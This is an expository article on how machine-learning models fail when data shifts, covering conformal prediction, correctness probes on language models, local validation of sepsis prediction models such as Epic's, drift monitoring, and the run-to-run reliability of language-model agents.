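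For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a model can meet a 90% target even if every definite answer it gives is wrong. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that it can do this by returning both labels for 90% of patients and a single wrong label for the other 10%. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. In their test on seven skin conditions, the overall rate was on target, but the sets contained the true label too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles.

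Exchangeability fails at a second hospital if the classifier tends to give the true label a lower probability there, because the new score is then more likely to be the largest of the ten. Mehrtens and colleagues saw the guarantee fail on Camelyon17 when they moved to new hospitals and when they changed only the mix of labels. Recalculating $\hat q$ with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. On the iWildCam photos, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the rate fell by roughly 10% from a target of 90%.

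Under covariate shift, a team can try to repair the guarantee without new labels. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each old case by how much more common such inputs are in the new setting, but these weights are hard to estimate for images. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) compared methods on microscope images of cells. The ordinary method missed its target by 5.4 percentage points on average, the weighted method by 4.0, and a new method that avoids estimating the weights directly by 1.6. The problem could be worse for X-rays, because a network can tell two hospitals' images apart almost perfectly, which means that few of the first hospital's images resemble the second's closely enough to receive a useful weight.

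Detecting a shift doesn't reveal how much it will harm a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the COVID-19 pandemic. The prediction sets were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but the actual share ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks. Three standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, and the strength of their signal was almost unrelated to how far that share fell.

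The model's reliance on its most important feature predicted the loss better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But this was measured on only eight tasks, and the relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks.

### Probes on language models

Learned probes have become popular for language models because a model's internal states contain information about whether its answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to test whether they still work on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. They kept the test questions fixed and varied the training data. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated least certain first and measuring the quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the ideal order.

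The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The simple probe uses internal states from the middle of the network. Sequence probability is the probability the model gives to its own answer, and computing it requires no training.

| Training data for the probe | Probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
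| Many datasets, leaving out the tested one | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probe beat sequence probability only when its training data came from the tested dataset. More elaborate probes could do worse than discarding answers at random. One scored 0.63 on familiar data but −0.27 after training on a different task. For long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance either (−0.01), so none of the methods was reliable on unfamiliar data.

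A probe trained on a new dataset can still detect whether answers are correct, so the model's internal states still contain that information. But how those states relate to correctness seems to change between datasets, so a pattern that marks wrong answers to trivia questions may mean something else in a summary.

The measured drop depends partly on how the answers are scored. With the automatic measure of factual consistency used in the table, the probe's score fell from 0.63 to 0.35 on a different task. When a language model judged the short answers instead, the same probe's score fell less, from 0.68 to 0.48. Stacey and colleagues didn't test larger language models.

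They then built a score that relies on the probe for familiar inputs and shifts towards sequence probability as inputs get further from the training data. For short answers, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 on a left-out dataset and 0.57 on a different task. It didn't solve the problem for long answers, where sequence probability was unreliable.

### When the warning score fails too

The probe results support a general objection to warning scores, which is that the model producing the score can fail to generalise for the same reasons as the classifier it is supposed to check. In the earlier marker example, the classifier labelled all ten X-rays "pneumonia" with scores above 0.9, though only three of the patients had it, so a threshold of 0.9 would have handed over none of the X-rays.

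A guarantee against every possible shift is impractical. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that such a guarantee must either assume something about the shift or let the model decline to answer. But a classifier that declined whenever an X-ray looked different from its training data might decline every X-ray from the second hospital.

The team can instead test the warning score the same way as the classifier. It should build the score without one hospital's data, then measure selective risk at that hospital, using the coverage it plans to use in practice. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing on both mild and severe shifts and including a simple baseline. For the X-ray classifier, the obvious baseline is the highest class probability, and the team should use a more complicated score only if it beats that baseline on the shifted data.

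The team should also set the threshold with labelled cases from the hospital that will use the classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a procedure for this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). If the classifier answers $m$ labelled cases at some threshold and gets $k$ wrong, the upper limit $b$ on its true selective risk solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

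where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With 4 mistakes in 200 answers and $\delta=5\%$, the measured risk is 2% and the limit is about 4.5%. A team that tries ten thresholds and picks the best should divide $\delta$ by ten, which raises the limit to about 6.2%. Even with no mistakes at all, it takes 59 answered cases to show that the risk at a single threshold is below 5%.

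Very high thresholds are hard to verify because few predictions pass them. On Camelyon17, Mehrtens and colleagues needed far more than 1,000 labelled images to guarantee any further gain in accuracy after rejecting 40% of cases.

Choosing a threshold locally doesn't help if the score ranks the cases badly. In the marker example, the labels would show that every threshold leaves too many mistakes, so the hospital would know not to use the classifier this way. The limit also applies only to patients like those in the labelled sample. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) therefore divides a model's deployment into periods, each with its own distribution, and allows for a new batch of labels after each period. A hospital that replaces its scanner would need to label some of the new images before trusting the old threshold.

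## Validating at the place of use and monitoring afterwards

Label-free estimates and warning scores rest on assumptions about how the hospital's patients differ from the training data. To find out how well the pneumonia classifier works there, the hospital has to compare the classifier's predictions with the true diagnoses of its own patients. This is called external validation, which means testing a finished model on labelled data from a place or time not used to build it.

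### Which cases to label, and how many

The team should label a random sample of the cases that the classifier would handle in use, or every such case over several weeks, because the mix of patients can change the result a lot. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure includes 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and many were presumably easy to recognise as low-risk. A hospital that wants warnings about admitted patients should therefore use the 0.75 figure.

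The sample should also cover every ward. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined were significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% in its intensive care unit. Some of that gap may reflect different numbers of patients in the two units.

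The team has to decide what counts as a case before it sees any results. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and got between 2,366 and 5,832 cases and AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94. The radiologists who label the X-rays shouldn't know the classifier's answers, because these could influence their own.

The number of labels depends on the margin of error the team will accept. For a 95% margin of $m$ around a proportion $p$, it needs about

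$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

If the team expects the classifier to catch 90% of pneumonia cases and wants to estimate this share (the sensitivity) to within five percentage points, it needs $n=1.96^2\times0.9\times0.1/0.05^2\approx139$ patients with pneumonia, since only they count towards sensitivity. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, the team must label about 1,390 X-rays to find that many. If the true sensitivity is nearer 60%, the team needs 369 pneumonia cases for the same margin, and so about 3,700 X-rays.

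Before anyone acts on the classifier's answers, the hospital can run it silently. The software processes every new X-ray and stores the answer, but doctors don't see it. Dutta and colleagues ran a model this way for five and a half months, scoring every patient every 15 minutes. A silent run can reveal problems that a test on old records misses, such as a blood result that is filed under the time the sample was taken but reached the computer three hours later. It is also the last chance to collect outcomes that the model hasn't influenced.

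### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known case of a model that fell short at the place of use. Epic, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it gave an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so 12% of the alerts were correct. In 660 of the cases it caught, the patients received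 antibiotics in time anyway. That leaves 183 cases in which an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 alerts.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

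Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before use. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold objection is weak because the AUC covers all thresholds, and a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of cases. The 183 patients are a better argument, but whether they justify nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much work each alert causes.

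Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. This is a different kind of evidence from AUC, because even a model with a modest AUC can help patients if staff respond well to its alerts.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of the first version in 77,000 adults. For the same patients, the model's AUC was 0.87 counting predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 counting only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 counting only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. This resembles leakage, because the model's most useful inputs arrive after a warning would help.

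### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. For the comparison below, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

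| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same sites, so the 2021 result from Michigan would have been a poor predictor of its performance at some other hospitals.

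The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. The reliability of alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth has a higher AUC than Oregon but more false alarms for each true one, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis patients caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

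Even the best of these figures can look much worse to the person receiving the alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. That score was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for the others. This method ignores false alerts that a sepsis patient set off earlier. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

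The 0.62 may understate the model's performance. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions, and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours, using models tuned to local patients. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, so the model's score did not benefit from most sepsis starting early.

### Predicting who will respond to treatment

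*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same problem in clinical trials, where researchers collect data much more carefully than hospitals do, so messy records are less likely to explain poor results. Its models used 217 variables from the start of treatment to try to predict which of 1,513 patients in five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. All five trials measured symptoms on the same scale.

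The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of remissions and non-remissions that a model gets right, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| On a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

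Two thirds of the fall in accuracy from 0.72 to 0.54 is ordinary overfitting, and one third comes from moving to another trial. Chekroud and colleagues summarise the result as high accuracy within a trial and chance-level accuracy outside it, but the models scored 0.72 on the patients they were trained on. On new patients from the same trial, the models were only modestly better than guessing.

They offer three possible reasons for the failure between trials: the patients differed too much from one trial to the next, the trials didn't record what matters (such as patients' social circumstances), or outcomes depend on details of how each trial was run. A model can't learn the effect of such details from one trial, because they are the same for everyone in it. Pooling four trials should have helped but didn't, although four is very few for learning how trials differ.

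### One model for everyone, or a test at every site

Some researchers conclude that a model should perform well at several sites before anyone adopts it. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, argued that the Michigan result shows the importance of external validation. *From bedside to bench* (2026) says such validation is essential for any tool meant for use beyond its original setting, but still relatively rare.

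Others think broad generalisability is the wrong goal. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020), Futoma, Simons and colleagues imagine a model that helps hospital A prevent outbreaks of an infectious diarrhoea. It fails at hospital B, which lacks hospital A's programme for controlling antibiotic use. They see no reason for hospital A to stop using it. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), the data scientist Nigam Shah makes an exception for models based on biology alone, which should work the same way for all people. For other models, he suggests hospitals share recipes for building local versions.

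Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before use and regularly afterwards. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between these cities. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) provides some evidence for local models. It found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own intensive-care data often beat complex ones trained elsewhere.

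The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. By the usual definition, a hospital's test of a model built elsewhere is an external validation, so the Michigan study was both an external and a local validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one favourable result is never enough to call a model validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

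Where they do disagree, local testing alone seems insufficient for two reasons. First, small hospitals have too few cases, so they need evidence from elsewhere. The two smallest hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, which gives a margin of error of about ten points on a sensitivity of 60%. Second, in the example of Futoma and colleagues, the model's failure at hospital B revealed how much it depended on the antibiotic programme. Hospital A needs to know this in case it ever ends the programme.

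But results from other sites can't replace the local test, as the thresholds in the sepsis study show. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) sensibly bases the required tests on where the model will be used. A model for one institution needs a test on later patients there, and a model for many institutions also needs a test across them.

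### Recalibrating or retraining

If the local test goes badly, the hospital can adjust the classifier's scores or retrain the classifier itself. Recalibration replaces each probability $p$ with a new one, $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The team only has to estimate $a$ and $b$, so a few hundred labelled cases can be enough. In the earlier label-shift example, where pneumonia fell from half of the patients to one in ten, $b=1$ and $a=\ln(1/9)\approx-2.2$. This divides the odds by nine, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

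Like temperature scaling, recalibration with a positive $b$ doesn't change the order of the patients, so it could not have raised a sepsis model's AUC of 0.63. Retraining can improve the order, but it usually requires far more data, and the retrained classifier then needs its own test. Dutta and colleagues had about 250,000 past encounters for training their local version.

### Alarms about drift

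A classifier that passes the local test can still get worse later, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner. The quickest check compares recent inputs with those from the validation period. The team can run a statistical test on each variable, such as patient age or image brightness, or train a second classifier to tell old X-rays from new ones. If the second classifier does much better than guessing, the inputs have drifted.

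Such an alarm doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen. With 10,000 patients in each period, a rise in average age from 60 to 61 is statistically significant (p < 0.001, if ages have a standard deviation of 18 years), but it would hardly affect a pneumonia classifier. A team that tests 50 variables every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a week. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, point out that many shifts have no effect on a given model and that some improve its performance. A fall in accuracy that triggers no alarm is more dangerous than a false alarm. If radiologists change their criteria for pneumonia, the images stay the same, so no test of the inputs will detect the change.

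Only labels can show whether accuracy has changed, and they arrive late. Suppose accuracy drops from 90% to 85% and the team labels 50 X-rays a week. The team needs about 250 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop in a single test (one-sided, at the 5% level). Those cases take five weeks to accumulate, and if the final diagnosis takes another four weeks, the hospital learns of the problem after about nine weeks. Until then, an input alarm is useful as a reason to label more cases immediately.

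### When treatment changes the labels

Once doctors act on a model's warnings, patient outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop organ failure if nobody intervened. Early antibiotics prevent it in 20 of them. The records then show 20 correct warnings instead of 40, so the model looks less accurate because its warnings led to effective treatment. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version may learn that such patients are at low risk. Futoma and colleagues cite a real case in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because they received more intensive care.

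Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the patient then counts as a correctly predicted case. They think the effect was small in their study, since sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one. The second reason is only partly reassuring, because the old alerts may have already affected the labels.

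They write that the problem has no standard solution. The cleanest one is to withhold the warnings from a random group of patients and compare outcomes, which also shows whether the model improves them. Beam and colleagues think there is likely no substitute for such trials. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* describes a trial of about 600 patients that compared standard care with standard care plus Epic's warnings. After five months, the hospital decided it would be unethical to go on without the system. A hospital that makes this decision loses its comparison group, so it should save the results of its silent run as a baseline.

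### Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

When accuracy falls, several things have often changed at once. Zhang and colleagues assign each change a share of the fall using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players.

Suppose 20% of X-rays came from portable machines and the rest from fixed ones. The pneumonia classifier was right for 74% of X-rays from portable machines and 94% of those from fixed machines, so its overall accuracy was 90%. A year later, half of the X-rays are portable. Radiologists have also changed their criteria for reading portable X-rays, which has cut the classifier's accuracy on them to 70%. Its overall accuracy is now 82%.

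To separate the two causes, the team works out the accuracy with only one of them:

- **Only the mix changes:** $0.5\times94+0.5\times74=84\%$
- **Only the criteria change:** $0.8\times94+0.2\times70=89.2\%$

The team can get the first figure by reweighting the old test set, counting each portable X-ray 2.5 times and each fixed one 0.625 times. The effect of a change depends on which came first. The new mix costs 6 points if it comes first (from 90% to 84%) and 7.2 if it comes second (from 89.2% to 82%). The new criteria cost 0.8 points if they come first and 2 if they come second, because they affect only portable X-rays, which are now more common. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

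| Change | If first | If second | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| More portable X-rays | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.6 points |
| New criteria | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 points |

The shares always add up to the whole fall, here 8 points. For a set $D$ of $n$ changes, let $v(C)$ be the effect on performance when only the changes in $C$ have happened. The share of change $d$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{C\subseteq D\setminus\{d\}}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}\big(v(C\cup\{d\})-v(C)\big)$$

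With ten changes there are 1,024 combinations to evaluate, so for larger sets one has to approximate.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained at four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data to create a shift with a known cause. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and what happened, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (about 30%) to age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Adding these patients worked better than retraining on the 250 southern patients, either alone or together with the original data.

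The method requires labels from both settings and a correct account of what causes what. If pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same, a team that treats the disease as the cause of the image will see one change, while a team that treats the image as the cause of the label will see two, one in the images and one in the diagnoses that go with them. As in conformal prediction, reweighting works only if some of the old X-rays resemble the new ones, which may not be true after a change of scanner.

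## Predicting the failures of language models and agents

The pneumonia classifier makes one kind of prediction from one kind of image. Suppose the hospital also wants a language model to handle patients' emails about appointments. The model would read each email, look up the patient, find a free slot, change the booking and write a reply. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in steps like these.

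The agent's mistakes are harder to predict than the classifier's. Its language model has learned from a large collection of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, so the hospital can't tell which emails differ from the training data. Contamination may also have inflated the model's scores on public tests. Patients can ask for anything, and a single email might cancel one appointment, move another and ask whether to stop taking a drug before a blood test. The agent may also get an email wrong that it handled correctly the day before, because random sampling or rounding can change a word in an early step, which can lead to a different search and then to a different booking.

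When tasks are this open-ended, the hospital first has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. By their standard, an agent fails if it moves the right appointment but breaks a privacy rule, and succeeds if it notices that it lacks information and hands the case to a person. They add that the evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it uses change.

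### Repeating a task and disturbing it

Most tests of agents report the success rate from a single run of each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a fuller procedure:

1. Run every task five times under the same conditions.
2. Reword each instruction in five ways that keep its meaning.
3. Make the agent's tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%.
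4. Change the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.
5. After each task, ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded.

They also have a language model search the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

The five identical runs give a measure called outcome consistency. If the agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, it is

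$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

Four successes in five runs give $(2\times0.8-1)^2=0.36$. Three successes give 0.04, and five give 1. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. With so few runs, the measure tends to be too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0, but it scores 0.2 on average because some sets of five runs are lopsided by chance.

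If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is only $0.9^5\approx59\%$. Another agent could have the same average success rate by always solving nine tasks in ten and never solving the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
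| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | more than 99.9% | 90% |
| True outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The hospital would probably prefer agent B, because it could find out which kinds of email the agent can't handle and send those to a person. Agent A could fail on any email. It nearly always succeeds within a few attempts, but the hospital could benefit from this only if someone checked each attempt before it took effect.

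For rewordings, tool failures and changed formats, the measure is the success rate under the disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. A fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9.

### Fifteen models from two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied the procedure to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest came out in early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents built on these models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer.

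Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. It rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. The models' confidence also became better at separating successes from failures on customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

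The formula for consistency may partly explain the weak trend in it. An old model that fails a task in all five runs scores 1 for that task, while a newer, better model that solves it in four of the five scores 0.36. The same effect could help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because those models have more ways to solve a task, but smaller models may instead fail more tasks in all of their runs.

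Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, also complicates the comparison. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They acknowledge that this may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to work best. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't let users change the temperature, so they ran on their default settings. Since reasoning models are mostly recent, the trend may partly come from comparing older models without random sampling to newer ones with it.

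Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. Other researchers found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, accuracy and calibration improved, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

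The remaining test is small, and a success rate of 70% on 26 tasks has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. Running each task a hundred times wouldn't remove this error, because the agent would still have attempted only 26 tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs from differences between tasks and from uncertainty in the final estimate.

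### Newer agents in repeated runs

Later models still vary a lot between runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. After every run, a program compared the database with the required final state and counted any missing, wrong or extra change as a failure.

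| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 solved almost half of the tasks 20 times in a row. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would do so for only about 0.03% of them. Its failures were concentrated in the other half, where it succeeded in 36% of runs, so it resembles agent B more than agent A. Kimi K3's average success rate was nine points lower, but the share of tasks it always solved was 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but few of them reliably. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs.

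Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally, after individually valid actions. A patient could therefore receive confirmation of a booking that the agent had got wrong.

A single run can't distinguish dependable successes from lucky ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 every time. One run would typically record about 17 passes, including about five on tasks that the model sometimes failed.

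The model with the highest average score isn't always the most dependable. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on expert-written tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |

A programmer who can check several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, and one who needs the first attempt to be right would do better with GPT-6 Astra. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, had the most stable benchmark score, staying within 0.4 points from run to run, although its results on individual tasks varied the most. These variations cancelled out in the average, so a stable benchmark score is no evidence that an agent will get the same result each time it attempts a task.

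### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs a separate measure even as models improve, because current agents are far from perfect accuracy and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would not need one.

A simple bound shows where the objection starts to hold. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, the share of tasks it solves in all of $k$ runs is at least

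$$1-k(1-a)$$

whether or not the runs are independent, because each failed run can spoil at most one task. At 99% accuracy, the agent must solve at least 95% of tasks in all five runs, so there is little left for a consistency measure to add. At 90%, the guarantee falls to 50%, and at 66.5% there is none. The objection may therefore be right about easy, routine emails quite soon while remaining wrong about harder ones. Even 99% may not be enough if the failures are serious. An agent that handles 1,000 emails a day would still get ten wrong.

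### Predicting success from what a task demands

Repeated runs show how an agent does on the test tasks, but to decide whether to give it a new task, the hospital would need a prediction before the agent starts. Researchers call a program that makes such predictions an assessor. *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores language models and assessors in pairs, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A weaker model may be more useful than a stronger one if an assessor can predict its failures.

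Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present the most developed assessor of this kind in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wrote rubrics for rating a question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a human panel.

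Fifteen language models answered the questions. To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions by the level of logical reasoning they required, excluded those with a higher level of any other demand, and plotted how the model's success rate fell as the level rose. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Its 18 abilities form its profile.

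For example, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, demand levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model gets 90.5% of them right. On the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark where the demands are around 4 or 5, it gets 13.3%. The model scores lower on GPQA, a science benchmark, than on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning. But GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

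Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on each model's past results to predict its probability of success from a question's demand levels. The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from tasks used in training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of one percentage point on tasks used in training and four on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question's text did equally well on tasks used in training, but its performance fell more on new ones.

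Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of Zhou and colleagues' work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This looks like a misreading of the study's AUC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which is not an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks.

An AUC of 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks is good enough to help choose between models or pick cases for review, but not to justify leaving the agent unsupervised. The AUC may also be lower at the hospital. The benchmarks mix simple date arithmetic with olympiad problems, which makes it easy to predict which questions a model will get wrong. Emails about appointments would mostly have similar demand levels, so failures would be harder to predict. Each benchmark question also has a single answer to grade, whereas an agent can fail at any of a dozen steps. Zhou and colleagues expect the method to need better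 automatic grading before it can cover such tasks.

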